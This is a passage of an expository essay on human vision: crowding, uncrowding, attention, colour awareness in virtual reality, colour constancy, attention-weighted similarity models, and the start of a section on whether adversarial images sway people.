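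Bouma's law also comes from sparse displays with a few flankers. In *Shrinking Bouma's window*, Bornet, Doerig and colleagues (2021) argue that such displays have led to wrong conclusions. They describe a method for studying dense displays, in which a computer selects and recombines displays over several generations. Wallis and colleagues discuss an experiment of this kind with a target line 6° from the centre of gaze. Turning just the two nearest lines, 0.75° away, greatly reduced crowding. Bouma's law would put the limit at 3°, so a simulation based on it predicted that a much larger area would have to change.

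### When more clutter helps

Michael Herzog, Mauro Manassi and their colleagues have found displays in which adding flankers makes a target easier to identify, an effect they call *uncrowding*. Their usual target is a vernier, two vertical lines placed end to end with a slight sideways offset, and the viewer says whether the lower line is to the left or right of the upper one. *Beyond Bouma's window* (Doerig, Bornet and colleagues, 2019) reports that people can do this in the periphery with an offset of less than 200 arcseconds, about a twentieth of a degree. A square around the vernier makes the task much harder, but adding more squares in a row on either side gradually makes it easier. *The Irreducibility of Vision* describes a version with the vernier 9° from fixation, in which performance returned almost to the level for the vernier alone.

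Fixed local pooling has trouble explaining this result. Bouma's law gives a window of 4.5° at 9° eccentricity, but the row of squares extends 8.5° to each side of the vernier. Squares outside the window can't change the averages inside it, and squares inside it only add more lines to those averages. Widening the window to include the whole row would add still more lines. The result also shows that the square around the vernier hadn't destroyed the information about the offset, because distant squares couldn't have restored it.

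Herzog and his colleagues propose that vision first sorts a scene into groups, and that elements interfere with each other only within a group. A lone square groups with the vernier inside it, but a row of squares forms its own group and leaves the vernier separate.

Doerig and colleagues tested many models on such displays, including the Texture Tiling Model, a pooling model developed by Ruth Rosenholtz and her colleagues that computes many texture statistics in each window. The model reproduced crowding but not uncrowding, and in its synthesised images the offset was no easier to see with seven squares than with one. The researchers ran this model on only some of their displays and judged the images by eye. However, Rosenholtz co-wrote the study, so it was not solely the work of the theory's opponents.

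Rosenholtz and colleagues accept that grouping matters but think it may help at a later stage, when the viewer decides what to answer. Pooling makes positions uncertain, so a viewer may register several line fragments without knowing which belong to the target. If the flankers form an obviously different object, the viewer can ignore them and report the item that differs. For example, a white letter among black ones is easier to identify. Rosen and Pelli found that this advantage shrank when they added rings of letters, some in the target's colour, so that colour no longer singled it out. A supporter of the grouping account could reply that the added letters also gave the target something to group with.

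On this view, windows of fixed size could still be correct if they preserve enough detail for later stages to use. Rosenholtz and colleagues acknowledge that their model fails on some vernier displays, where extra flankers make its representation of the target worse. *Global and high level effects in crowding* (2021) then tested the model against six earlier studies. The model explained none of their high-level effects and behaved like a much simpler pooling model. Cues to the target couldn't account for the grouping effects either. These results are strong evidence against this particular model, though one using different statistics might do better.

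Schwetlick, Manassi and colleagues (2025), in *Does surface completion fail to support uncrowding?*, call the grouping theory "almost trivial or tautological", because it holds that crowding occurs when the target appears to belong with the flankers. Testing it requires a measure of grouping that doesn't depend on crowding. In 2024, Moore and Zheng tried to influence grouping directly. Long flanking lines crowd a vernier less than short ones, so they cut gaps in long lines and added notched discs meant to make the gaps look like bars passing in front. The discs didn't reduce crowding. But when Schwetlick and colleagues asked 15 people what they saw in the periphery, most ratings favoured separate sets of lines over one long set behind bars. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether seeing the lines as continuous would have reduced crowding.

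Grouping also seems to take time. In *Dynamics of vision*, Morea, Herzog and colleagues (2025) flanked a vernier with plain lines, rectangles or drawings of cubes. When the display lasted 160 milliseconds, the cubes and rectangles interfered less than the lines, even though they contained the same lines plus others. At 20 milliseconds, all three interfered strongly and about equally. Showing the cubes alone for 20 milliseconds beforehand reduced their interference again, even when the vernier appeared up to a second later. A preview did not help with plain lines, so a warning that the target was coming can't explain the effect.

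### Do cues and practice shrink the critical spacing?

In *Precueing attention to the target location diminishes crowding* (2010), Yeshurun and Rashal asked students which way a letter T was turned. The T appeared between two Hs, one above and one below, at 3°, 5° or 9° from the centre of gaze. On half the trials, a green dot appeared beside the T's location 120 milliseconds before the T appeared. On the other half, a disc at the centre gave no information about location. The letters disappeared too quickly for anyone to move their eyes to them.

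A cue might make people more accurate at every spacing without changing how far the flankers' interference reaches. To separate the two, Yeshurun and Rashal fitted a curve to each person's accuracy:

accuracy = a(1 − e^(−k(d − i)))

Here d is the distance to the flankers, a is the accuracy when they are far away, k is how quickly accuracy rises with distance, and i is the distance at which the rise begins. The critical spacing is the distance at which accuracy reaches 90% of a, which is i + 2.3/k. The cue reduced the critical spacing at all three eccentricities, and a second estimation method gave the same result. The cue therefore did more than raise a, which would have left the critical spacing unchanged. With the flankers at the closest distance, though, accuracy was near chance with or without the cue.

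*Transient attention equally reduces visual crowding in radial and tangential axes* found that attention reduced crowding by a similar amount for radial and tangential flankers. It suggests that attention may shrink the receptive fields of cells near the attended spot, so that the target and flankers no longer fall in the same pooling area. Pooling would still be compulsory, but the size of the pooling area would change with attention.

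However, Scolari and co-workers found in 2007 that a cue improved accuracy but did not significantly reduce critical spacing. Yeshurun and Rashal suggest that the cue partly masked the target because it appeared exactly where the target would be. Their own result supports that explanation, but Kurzawski and colleagues wrote in 2023 that researchers still lacked a consensus. Wallis and colleagues also found little evidence that cues helped people tell photographs from synthesised copies.

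Practice also reduces crowding. In Kurzawski and colleagues' study, results improved by less than 10% in a second session for the font they used most, and by more for an unfamiliar font in the periphery. They also cite a training study by Susana Chung in which 60 blocks of 100 trials produced a 62% improvement. Practice could shrink the pooling area or help people make better use of the information left after pooling, and we can't tell which from a lower threshold alone.

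### The same change, alone and in clutter

Adding a short stroke to the bottom of an F turns it into an E. A viewer looking 10° away can tell that it is an E if the letter is alone and large enough, but may be unable to identify it if there are other letters a degree away on either side. The same pixels change by the same amount in both cases, so both changes count equally towards a perturbation budget, but among other letters the change may not affect the viewer's answer.

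Crowding mainly impairs identification, so the viewer may still detect that a letter is there. In a related illusion, small marks can disappear altogether. Bertamini, Oletto and Contemori (2024), in *The Role of Uniform Textures in Making Texture Elements Visible*, covered a screen with a grid of squares and added short slanted lines. When the lines were in the middle of the squares, people most often reported seeing them across the full 52° width of the screen. When the same lines were at the corners, touching the grid, people most often reported seeing them only within the central 6°.

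Nearby contours can hide a small change, but objects well outside Bouma's window can make it visible again, an effect called uncrowding. Looking directly at the change usually reveals it too, because the average critical spacing at the centre of gaze is only about 0.08°.

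## Does paying attention change which differences people see?

Someone looking at the dog's nose in the photograph can attend to the lawn without moving their eyes. This might help them notice scrambled grass, but it may not if their visual system has already averaged away the arrangement of the blades. Freeman and Simoncelli tested whether attention helps in two control experiments on their texture model, and the results suggest that the answer is not a simple yes.

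### Better performance, but perhaps the same limit

In one control experiment, a short line at the centre of the screen pointed to whichever of six sections of the display had the largest pixel differences between the two synthesised images. The line appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a blank of the same length, so viewers had time to shift their attention before the first image. The other experiment doubled the viewing time.

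Viewers generally did better with the cue and with the longer viewing time, but their critical scaling did not change significantly in either case (P = 0.30 for the cue and 0.18 for the longer viewing time). A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large by chance if there is no real effect, and researchers usually call a difference significant if its P value is below 0.05.

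With only four people, the average shift in critical scaling would have needed to be about 1.6 times the standard deviation of the individual shifts to reach significance. The experiments do count against a very large shift, because even with the cue or the longer view, the critical scaling for texture stayed significantly above that for spectral energy, which was about half as large.

Research on object recognition shows how a small sample can mislead. Li and co-workers tested five people, two of them authors, and found that none became significantly worse at detecting objects in peripheral scenes when a second task occupied their attention. *Object detection in natural scenes* analysed 34 people as a group and found that attention improved peripheral detection in every experiment. It also notes that four of Li's five participants had done worse with divided attention. The later study's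 central task may have been more demanding, which could explain part of the disagreement.

### Losing the colour from most of a scene

Attention has a much clearer effect on whether people notice missing colour. In *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020) had 160 people explore 360° videos of real places, such as a symphony rehearsal, in virtual-reality headsets that tracked their gaze. The participants had no other task.

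The fifth video stayed in full colour for seven seconds. Over the next five seconds, the colour drained from everything except a region around the point of gaze, which moved with the person's eyes. The video stayed that way for the last eight seconds. The region had full colour out to 4° and then faded, reaching complete grey at a radius that differed between four groups of 40 people. The experimenters then asked a series of increasingly specific questions, ending with whether the person had noticed anything different about the colours.

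| Distance from gaze at which the scene became fully grey | People who did not notice |
|---|---|
| 10° | 30% |
| 17.5° | 50% |
| 25° | 65% |
| 32.5° | 83% |

Almost a third of the first group missed the loss of colour outside a circle with a radius of 10°, which covers less than 5% of the visual field. When the experimenters then put each person back in the same scene and switched the outer colour on and off, every participant could see the difference clearly. The two versions were therefore distinguishable, even though some participants had not noticed the change at first.

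The eye's anatomy doesn't explain the misses either. According to Cohen and colleagues, the outer retina still has roughly 4,000 cones per square millimetre, and people see colour there nearly as well as at the centre if the coloured area is large enough. They suggest attention stays close to where people are looking or about to look when they explore a scene. They also think crowding from clutter contributed to the misses.

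In a second experiment, 20 people who had taken part in the first searched for the loss of colour and pressed a button when they saw it. The coloured region grew after each success and shrank after each miss, until people were catching about half of the changes. On average this happened at a radius of about 37.5°, close to the 45° edge of the display. In the first experiment, where people weren't looking for a change, half noticed it at 17.5°. The difference is large, but the comparison is loose because the first experiment counted people who noticed a single event and the second counted how many events experienced searchers caught.

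People still have some information about colour beyond 37.5°. The researchers excluded anyone who pressed the button on more than 10% of the trials without a change. A hit rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 10% give a d′ of about 1.3, well above zero, and fewer false alarms would make it higher.

The slow fade may have helped to hide the change in the first experiment, since people often miss slow colour changes even in a large central object, as *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli* confirms. But people also miss strange colours when nothing fades. Cohen and Rubenstein (2020), in *How much color do we see in the blink of an eye?*, showed people snapshots of colourful scenes and then, without warning, one in which most of the image had lost its colour or had the wrong hues. Many viewers did not notice, although they had looked for long enough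 to identify and describe the scene. Cohen, Ostrand and colleagues (2021) likewise found that people routinely missed drastic alterations to whole scenes, even when they looked at them for hundreds of milliseconds.

### Can attention change resolution and appearance?

In the colour experiments, paying attention let people notice a difference that was already large enough to see. Other researchers argue that attention can also change how finely people see. In 1998, Yaffa Yeshurun and Marisa Carrasco asked people to detect a patch of lines whose tilt differed from that of the lines around it. People normally do this best some distance from the centre of gaze. A cue at the patch's location improved detection further out but worsened it near the centre.

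Yeshurun and Carrasco concluded that attention sharpens visual resolution. This helps far from the centre of gaze, where vision is too coarse for the task, but hurts near the centre, where vision is already too fine to pick up the texture as a whole. If the cue had only made people more alert or careful, it should have helped everywhere.

This is hard to reconcile with a limit that attention never changes. The type of cue may matter. Yeshurun and Carrasco used a sudden cue near the target, as did the later experiment in which a green dot reduced the critical spacing for crowding. Freeman and Simoncelli used a line at the centre, and viewers had to shift their attention voluntarily, over a sixth of the display. They did not test a sudden cue, but acknowledged that some sudden cues may reduce critical spacing. They wrote that if attention did lower the critical scaling, they would take it as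 a sign that receptive fields had shrunk.

Researchers also disagree about whether attention changes how things look. In *Attention alters appearance* (2004), Carrasco, Sam Ling and Sarah Read showed people two striped patches, one on each side of the gaze point, and asked them to report the tilt of the one with higher contrast. A brief cue beside one patch made people more likely to choose it, as if attention had raised its apparent contrast. Keith Schneider and Marcell Komlos objected in 2008 that the cue might just bias people's choice when the patches look alike. When they asked people whether the two contrasts were equal, they found no effect of the cue on appearance. Carrasco's group replied that equality judgments are a less sensitive test.

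If Carrasco and her colleagues are right, two patches that look the same when a viewer attends to both equally may look different when the viewer attends to one of them. A claim about metamers would then have to specify attention as well as gaze. If Schneider and Komlos are right, the cue changes the viewer's answer but not whether the patches look the same.

### Unseen, forgotten or unreported?

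A person who reports noticing nothing may have missed the change, seen it and forgotten it, or seen something and decided not to mention it.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that people could be aware of losing the colour from most of their view and forget it moments later, but they accept that questions asked afterwards can't rule this out. Hirschhorn, Biderman and colleagues (2024), in *Using virtual reality to induce multi-trial inattentional blindness*, made forgetting a less likely explanation by asking repeatedly. Participants rode a virtual bus through a city and earned money by tracking one of three bees. The bees flew in front of pictures on the bus stops, so people following them also looked at the pictures. After each of 40 rides, the experimenters asked about the picture. Participants had looked towards the pictures for seconds and soon knew to expect the question, yet on most rides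 they didn't notice the picture.

The bus experiment also shows that people can miss an object even when it isn't in the periphery. Hirschhorn and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people failed to report an unexpected object while it was still on the screen, which left them even less time to forget it. The researchers still consider a memory failure possible.

The third explanation concerns how much evidence a person requires before saying "yes". Signal detection theory calls this the *criterion* and measures it as

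c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

where H and FA are again the hit and false alarm rates. A c of zero means no preference for either answer, and a positive c means reluctance to say yes. In the largest experiment by Nartker and colleagues, a green or orange shape crossed the screen for five seconds while people counted how often white squares bounced off the edges. The hit rate of 71% and false alarm rate of 7.3% given earlier come from this experiment, and they imply a c of 0.45. People were therefore cautious about saying that they had noticed something.

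As a group, people who said they had noticed nothing were still slightly sensitive to the shape's colour (d′ = 0.12) and form (d′ = 0.23), but had no detectable sensitivity to its location. In another experiment, a line flashed for 200 milliseconds, and even the 204 people who were highly confident they had noticed nothing could locate it somewhat better than chance (d′ = 0.34). Some people therefore say they noticed nothing out of caution. But a d′ of 0.12 corresponds to only about 52% correct when an unbiased person chooses between two equally likely answers, so caution alone does not explain well why so many people miss a large coloured shape.

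### Is experience outside attention rich or sparse?

These explanations are part of a long-running dispute about how much people experience at any moment. On the *rich* view, people experience far more than they can remember or report. On the *sparse* view, they experience little of what they don't attend to, and their impression of seeing a detailed scene is partly mistaken.

Zohar Bronfman and colleagues defended the rich view in *We See More Than We Can Report* (2014). People briefly saw four rows of six coloured letters and tried to remember the letters in one row. They could also judge whether the colours in the other rows were varied or similar, and doing so didn't make them worse at remembering letters. On the rich view, people experience the colours at an early, detailed stage of vision, before attention moves a small part of the information into lasting memory.

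Hawkins, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision*, repeated the task with a ring of 24 letters about 21° from the centre of gaze. In their second experiment, with 21 people, sensitivity to colour variety (d′) was 1.69 in the quarter of the ring that people attended to and 0.96 in the rest. People could therefore still judge the colour variety of unattended letters this far from the centre, but their letter recall fell from 50.8% to 45.1% when the colour question was about those letters.

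Attention may not explain the whole difference. The question about the attended region covered six letters, while the other covered 18. People also answered all the questions about the attended region in the first half of the experiment, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison. Hawkins and colleagues recommend a stricter design that varies where people attend from trial to trial. Jackson-Nielsen, Cohen and Pitts (2017), in *Perception of ensemble statistics requires attention*, go further and argue that even summary impressions of a group of items depend on attention.

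Defenders of the rich view can also reinterpret what people miss. *An embarrassment of richnesses* argues that someone who misses a person in a gorilla suit may still experience the colours, shapes and movement, and only fail to recognise the figure. The virtual-reality experiment is harder to explain this way, because colour itself was missing. A defender could reply that people experienced the grey but didn't register it as odd. Asking people whether they noticed anything can't settle this, because both sides expect the same answer.

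What people know about a scene also affects what they notice. According to Nautilus' *We're Not So Blind to Detail After All*, Michael Cohen and his colleagues let some people get to know pictures before searching them for changes, and these people detected the changes more easily. People who miss a change in an unfamiliar picture may therefore be able to take in more of it than their result suggests.

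### Why might a grey periphery look coloured?

Proponents of the sparse view need to explain why people think they see colour that isn't there. One proposal is *inflation*, in which people overestimate how much they see in the periphery. In some detection experiments, people are more willing to report a target in the periphery than at the centre, whether or not it is there. If they likewise accept weak evidence of colour in the periphery, they could mistake a grey street for a coloured one. Beatson and colleagues describe preliminary findings that this bias for unattended peripheral targets persisted even after experimenters told people about it or gave them feedback on every trial.

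This looser criterion and the caution that Nartker and colleagues found can both hold, because people were answering different questions. People watching for a known target may say yes on weak evidence, while people who have been counting bounces may hesitate to claim that they saw something unusual. In the colour experiment, both tendencies would lead people to say that nothing was wrong.

Inflation should also make people overconfident, but the evidence for that is mixed. Toscani, Mamassian and Valsecchi (2021), in *Underconfidence in peripheral vision*, had 15 people judge the tilt of a striped patch at the centre of gaze and another 30° away, then say which answer was more likely to be right. When people were equally accurate at both places, they trusted the central answer more. Beatson and colleagues report the reverse for a task that suits peripheral vision, judging whether a scene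 was a beach, desert, forest or mountain. Toscani and colleagues conclude that overconfidence can't explain why the whole visual field seems uniform. But their experiment doesn't rule out a looser criterion for detection, because choosing the more reliable of two answers is a different judgment from saying whether something is there.

Beatson and colleagues think that the brain also supplies some of the missing content. Familiar objects tend to look tinged with their usual colour, so a banana has to be slightly blue before people call it grey. This bias is stronger 10° from the centre of gaze than at the centre, presumably because colour signals are less reliable away from the centre. What people look at directly can also affect how nearby areas appear. In one experiment, people judged part of an object to be darker when they looked at a dark area of the same object, but the effect disappeared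 when they looked at a spot outside the object.

It isn't clear that processes like these hid the missing colour in virtual reality. Beatson and colleagues suggest that the brain may fill in details mainly for objects that people attend to, and that inflation may account for the rest, with people assuming that the unattended part of a scene is normal. But when Cohen's participants attended to the periphery, they saw that it was grey. If filling-in had hidden the loss of colour, attention must have weakened the filling-in. The result fits more easily with inflation. Beatson and colleagues leave the role of attention open.

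Ruth Rosenholtz doubts that attention explains as much as psychologists often assume. *Demystifying visual awareness* argues that many striking failures to notice things come instead from the loss of detail in peripheral vision and from a limit on how complex a decision people can make at one time. Lost detail can't explain the colour results, because everyone saw the grey once they knew about it. The limit on decisions might explain them, because someone exploring a street is already deciding where to look and what is going on, and may not also be checking whether the edges have colour. Telling them to look for grey directs their attention to the periphery, but it also gives them a much simpler decision to make. The virtual-reality experiments changed attention and the decision together, so they can't show which one mattered.

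On either account, whether people noticed the missing colour depended heavily on what they were looking for, so attention and instructions clearly affect which differences go *unnoticed*. It is less certain whether they affect which images are *indistinguishable*, except that they cannot recover a difference the cones have already discarded. Voluntary attention had no detectable effect on critical scaling in four people, but sudden cues may sharpen resolution and reduce the spacing at which crowding occurs. Attention can affect the label a viewer gives if the change bears on the category, as when the ball becomes an apple, but it is unlikely to matter for *same-label* changes such as added grain.

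## Does the task change which images people treat as the same?

People could see that colour was missing once experimenters told them to look for it. Instructions can also change what people say about a difference they have already seen. Suppose someone compares two photographs of the dog's red ball, one taken in sunlight and one in shade, where the light is bluer. They may say no when asked whether the two reds look the same, but will probably say yes if asked whether it is the same ball. Both answers are correct, and the viewer can give them without moving their eyes.

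### Matching the light or matching the paper

Vision scientists have studied this kind of ambiguity in *colour constancy*, the tendency of a surface to keep its apparent colour when the light on it changes. In 1986, Lawrence Arend and Adam Reeves showed three people two arrays of coloured patches on a screen, simulating the same papers under two kinds of daylight, one bluer than the other. Participants adjusted a patch in one array to match its partner in the other. In one task they matched hue and saturation (how vivid the colour is), and in the other they tried to make the patch look like a piece of the same paper.

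Researchers often score such matches with a constancy index:

index = 1 − a/b

Here b is how far the change of light should move the paper's colour on a colour chart, and a is how far the person's setting is from the correct place. If the colour should move 10 units and the person moves it only 6, a is 4 and the index is 0.6. An index of 1 means the person allowed fully for the light, while 0 means they made no allowance and reproduced the light reaching their eyes from the original patch.

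Foster's *Table of Color Constancy Indices and Experimental Methods* (2017) lists average indices of 0.20 for Arend and Reeves's hue matches and 0.52 for their paper matches. The same people, looking at the same arrays, therefore allowed for about a fifth of the change in light in the hue task and about half in the paper task.

Three people are too few to establish the size of an effect, but Troost and de Weert, Cornelissen and Brenner, Bäuml, Kuriki and Uchikawa, and Reeves and co-workers all later compared the two kinds of judgment, using slightly different wording. The table gives Foster's figures for these studies.

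| Experiment | People | Index for "same paper" | Index for "same hue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arend and Reeves, 1986 | 3 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Troost and de Weert, 1991 | 14 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Cornelissen and Brenner, 1995 | 5 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Bäuml, 1999 | 8 for paper, 6 for hue | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Reeves and co-workers, 2008 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Kuriki and Uchikawa, 1996 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Kuriki and Uchikawa, 1996, with a different light for each eye | 4 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

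The paper question gave the higher index every time, but the gap ranged from 0.05 to 0.56. Kuriki and Uchikawa's small gaps are probably related to adaptation, the way the eye adjusts its sensitivity to the prevailing light. *Color constancy in real-world settings* points out that people can't adapt fully to either light when both are in view, as they were in Arend and Reeves's displays. Kuriki and Uchikawa used real illuminated papers and let people adapt to each light in turn. If adaptation removes most of the colour shift before people judge the colours, the two questions have nearly the same answer. The effect of the instructions therefore also depends on the viewing conditions.

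People in matching experiments like these usually look back and forth freely, so different instructions might also lead them to look in different places. That could explain some of the difference, though it seems unlikely to explain a gap as large as Bäuml's.

Researchers now word such tasks carefully. In *Human color constancy in cast shadows*, people adjusted a patch until it had no colour. "No colour" could mean that the light from the patch looks grey, or that the patch looks like grey paper under coloured light. Nine of the twelve people in one experiment didn't know its purpose. The researchers expected these nine to struggle without careful instructions, so they added practice trials with a sheet of greys.

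### Similarity with attention weights

Outside colour experiments, people often have to combine several properties to decide how alike two things are. Nosofsky (1989), in *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, used a model from 1986 in which each property counts in proportion to the attention a person gives it. In its simplest form, the similarity between two items is

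s = exp(−c Σ w·|difference|)

For each property, the model multiplies the difference between the items by an attention weight, w, and then adds up the results. The weights add up to 1, so giving one property more weight leaves less for the others. The constant c sets how quickly similarity falls as differences grow. Identical items have a similarity of 1, and very different items have a similarity close to 0.

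Suppose each toy in a box has two numbers, the first for colour and the second for shape. A red ball, A, is at (0, 0). A red brick, B, is at (0.1, 1.0), because its colour is close to A's but its shape is very different. A slightly squashed green ball, C, is at (0.8, 0.1). Let c be 3.

A child sorting the toys by colour might have weights of 0.9 for colour and 0.1 for shape. The weighted difference between the red ball and the brick is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.19, and their similarity is exp(−0.57), or 0.57. The similarity between the two balls is only 0.11. If the child sorts by shape instead, with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the red ball's similarity to the brick falls to 0.07 and its similarity to the green ball rises to 0.60. With equal weights the similarities are 0.19 and 0.26, so neither toy is much like the red ball. The toys' coordinates are the same in all three cases.

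Nosofsky tested the model on 16 semicircles that combined four sizes with four angles of a line inside them. The differences were small, with radii from 4.5 to 5.4 mm. One group of students saw each figure for 150 milliseconds and tried to report its size and angle. Nosofsky used their mistakes to build a map that placed figures they often confused close together. Other groups learned to sort the figures into two categories, some by size and some by angle.

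Nosofsky then kept the map fixed and looked for the weights that best predicted the sorting. The weight on angle was 0.10 for people sorting by size and 0.98 for people sorting by angle. With these weights, the model explained more than 99% of the variation in how often people put each figure in each category. With equal weights, it explained 97.0% for size and 86.4% for angle. (Because the figures were easy to confuse, Nosofsky used squared differences in place of the simple ones above.)

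The difference is clearest for one figure in the angle task. It was the largest size, with its line at 54°, and nobody had told the students its category. It closely resembled a figure of the same size with its line at 58°, which they had learned to put in the second category. Students put the 54° figure in the first category 57% of the time. The model predicted 18% with equal weights and 56% with fitted weights.

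These weights describe people who had learned the rule well. Nosofsky analysed only 37 of the 44 people who sorted by size and 41 of the 83 who sorted by angle, because the others had not reached a set level of accuracy. Some of those left out may have spread their attention more evenly, or not understood the task.

### What attention does to responses in the brain

A change in weights could mean that the brain represents the figures differently, or only that people use the same representation differently. Recordings from monkeys give some evidence that the representation itself can change.

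Sereno and Lehky (2018), in *Attention Effects on Neural Population Representations for Shape and Location Are Stronger*, recorded from brain cells in two macaques. Some were in AIT, near the end of the *ventral stream*, the pathway most involved in recognising objects. Others were in LIP, part of the *dorsal stream*, which helps guide movements.

At the start of each trial, a cue told the monkey which task to do. While the monkey looked at the centre of the screen, a simple shape appeared off to one side. After a delay, three shapes appeared together. In the shape task, the monkey had to look at the one that matched the earlier shape, wherever it was. In the location task, it had to look at whichever shape was in the earlier position. Sereno and Lehky analysed the responses to the first shape, when the image and the direction of gaze were the same in both tasks and the monkey had not yet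 seen the three options.

For each pair of shapes, they calculated a distance:

distance = 1 − r

Here r is the correlation between the two sets of responses across all recorded cells. The distance is 0 when two shapes produce the same pattern of activity and 1 when the patterns are unrelated.

In AIT, neural responses to different shapes were further apart when the monkeys attended to shape than when they attended to location. Most of this difference arose because the shapes became less distinct when the monkeys didn't need them. Attending to location reduced the distances between shapes by 16.9% compared with passive viewing, while attending to shape changed them by only 1.1%, which was not statistically significant.

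This resembles the red and green balls becoming less similar when colour matters and more similar when it doesn't. But the distances between *locations* don't fit the simple formula. Attending to shape increased these distances by 22.9% in AIT compared with passive viewing, whereas attending to location had no significant effect. If attention moved a fixed amount of weight from location to shape, the locations should have become closer together. Nosofsky's formula may describe people's choices well without describing how these cells respond.

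Attention also warped the arrangement in AIT, changing some distances more than others. To test for this, Sereno and Lehky scaled and rotated one arrangement to fit another as closely as possible, then checked whether the remaining mismatch was larger than chance would produce. For shapes, it was larger between the shape task and passive viewing, but not between the shape task and the location task. For locations, it was larger in both comparisons. They found no significant warping in LIP, although a few results there were borderline.

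Sereno and Lehky tested each cell with only three of the eight shapes during the attention tasks, because testing all eight would have taken more than three hours per cell. They estimated the cell's responses to the other shapes by assuming that attention multiplies all of its responses by the same factor. They argue that errors in these estimates would add noise and make real effects harder to find. That is plausible, but the estimated distances between shapes still depend on the assumption. The shape task was also probably harder, since the monkeys responded more slowly in it. But difficulty alone doesn't explain the results, because the distances during the easy passive task were close to those in the shape task.

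### A looser kind of metamer

Raina and colleagues asked people whether a picture matched a photograph they had seen five seconds earlier. The image generator, MetamerGen, used a blurred copy of the whole photograph and detailed patches, about 1.2° wide, from wherever the viewer had looked.

In the main experiment, people answered "same" to 29.4% of the generated pictures. When Raina and colleagues showed 12 other people pictures made from randomly chosen patches, the rate was 27.7%, not significantly different. Choosing patches based on where each viewer had looked therefore did little to raise the overall rate.

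A further test with ten people separated the two inputs.

| What the generator used | Pictures judged "same" |
|---|---|
| Detailed patches and blurred copy | 54.5% |
| Blurred copy only | 45.8% |
| Detailed patches only | 8.4% |

Without the blurred copy, the program reproduced the places people had looked at but invented most of the rest, and viewers usually noticed. The blurred copy alone preserved the layout of the scene, which was often enough for people to accept the picture. Similarity in content to the original weakly predicted their answers, but pixel-by-pixel similarity didn't. Even the best combination of measures in the main experiment explained only about 4% of the variation in their answers.

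The 54.5% is odd, because the same program had scored only 29.4% with people from the same population. Raina and colleagues suggest that the pictures made from detailed patches alone were so easy to reject that the others seemed close to the original by comparison, which made people more willing to say "same". If so, including those easily rejected pictures nearly doubled the rate, with no change in the instructions.

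Signal detection theory shows how this could happen without any change in sensitivity (d′). If "different" counts as the correct answer for a generated picture, people were correct 70.6% of the time in the main experiment and 45.5% of the time in the smaller one. To illustrate with invented figures, if they also wrongly said "different" to 10% of the original photographs in the main experiment and 2.6% in the smaller one, d′ would be about 1.8 in both. The rate of "same" answers alone therefore can't show how well people tell the pictures apart.

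Raina and colleagues use "scene metamer" for two scenes that a viewer understands in the same way, which is looser than the usual meaning of "metamer". A "same" answer depends on memory and on how close a match the viewer requires, so many scene metamers are better described as images whose differences went unnoticed than as indistinguishable images. They are reasonable to study if the aim is to learn what people retain from a scene, but a 54.5% rate of scene metamers doesn't mean that people were unable to distinguish over half of the pictures from the originals.

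### Do only decisions change?

A sceptic could accept these results but argue that the task never changes what people see. People might perceive an image the same way whatever the question, and use different parts of that perception to answer different questions.

Some of the evidence fits well with the idea that the task changes what people report without changing what they see. If Raina and colleagues are right, the easy pictures changed people's standard for saying "same" and need not have changed how anything looked. In the colour experiments, the same person could match either the hue or the paper, so they must have had some information about both. The instructions may only have changed which one they reported.

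The monkey recordings are harder to explain this way, because attention changed the responses to the shape before the monkey had any options to choose between. But AIT is a late stage of vision, and Sereno and Lehky didn't measure whether the monkeys became worse at telling shapes apart when they attended to location. A change in these cells might alter how a shape looks, or how easily later areas can use the information.

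Sorting data can't settle the matter either. Nosofsky called it an important but unexplored question whether the attention weights reflect perception or judgment, and the mathematics allows both. In a rival model, the same figure produces a slightly different impression each time, and the amount of random variation, σ, can differ between size and angle. If

c·w = 1/(2σ²)

for each property, the rival model puts the boundary between the categories in exactly the same place as the model with squared differences. A large weight on angle therefore has the same effect on the boundary as a less noisy perception of angle. People might sort by angle because they see it more precisely or because they rely on it more.

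A better test would be to direct people's attention to size or angle and then measure their sensitivity (d′) to the same small difference in angle. If d′ changed, a shift in people's readiness to say "different" (their criterion) could not fully explain the result. If only the criterion changed, the sceptic's account would be enough to explain the result for that task.

Whether attention changes how people see images or only how they judge them, it can change a model's score on a benchmark of human answers, because the benchmark contains only the answers. Suppose people shown the three toys must say whether the brick or the green ball is more like the red ball. A simple version of Nosofsky's rule gives the probability of each choice by dividing its similarity to the red ball by the sum of the two similarities. People attending to colour would then choose the brick 84% of the time, and people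 attending to shape would choose it 10% of the time. A model that always chooses the brick would agree closely with the first group and hardly at all with the second.

If the benchmark pools equal numbers of people from each group, they choose the brick 47% of the time. Most people in each group had a clear preference, but the pooled result looks like indecision. A model trained to reproduce the 47% would match neither group. Labels have the same weakness, because choosing the better of two labels for an image is a different task from naming what it shows.

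Researchers already use human colour constancy as a standard for models. *Human-aligned evaluation of a pixel-wise DNN color constancy model* compares a neural network with people and finds high constancy in both under normal conditions. When the researchers removed particular cues to the light, such as the colours immediately around an object, the network's constancy fell in a pattern similar to people's. Comparing these patterns is more informative than comparing a single average, which could be 0.20 or 0.52 for the same people and displays depending on the question they were asked. But the pattern might depend on the question too, because a cue that helps people recognise the same paper under a new light need not help them match its hue.

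## Can images made to fool machines also sway people?

People's answers about adversarial images also depend on the question. When researchers shortened the viewing time, changed the question or made the images with different networks, people's answers often shifted in the same direction as the network's. The earlier belief that adversarial perturbations don't affect people came mostly from cases where people looked for as long as they liked and named the obvious object.

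### A first test with very brief views

Elsayed and colleagues tested 38 people in 2018. Each person looked at a cross in the middle of a screen and then saw a photograph, about 14° wide, for 63 or 71 milliseconds. Ten high-contrast random patterns, lasting 20 milliseconds each, followed immediately to cut short the processing of the photograph. The viewer then pressed one of two buttons to classify the photograph, such as "cat" or "dog". Other sessions used spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage.

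People make some mistakes even on unaltered photographs when they see them so briefly, so a small extra effect can show up in their error rate. The short view also leaves little time for later brain areas to send signals back to earlier ones, a kind of feedback that the networks in the study lacked.

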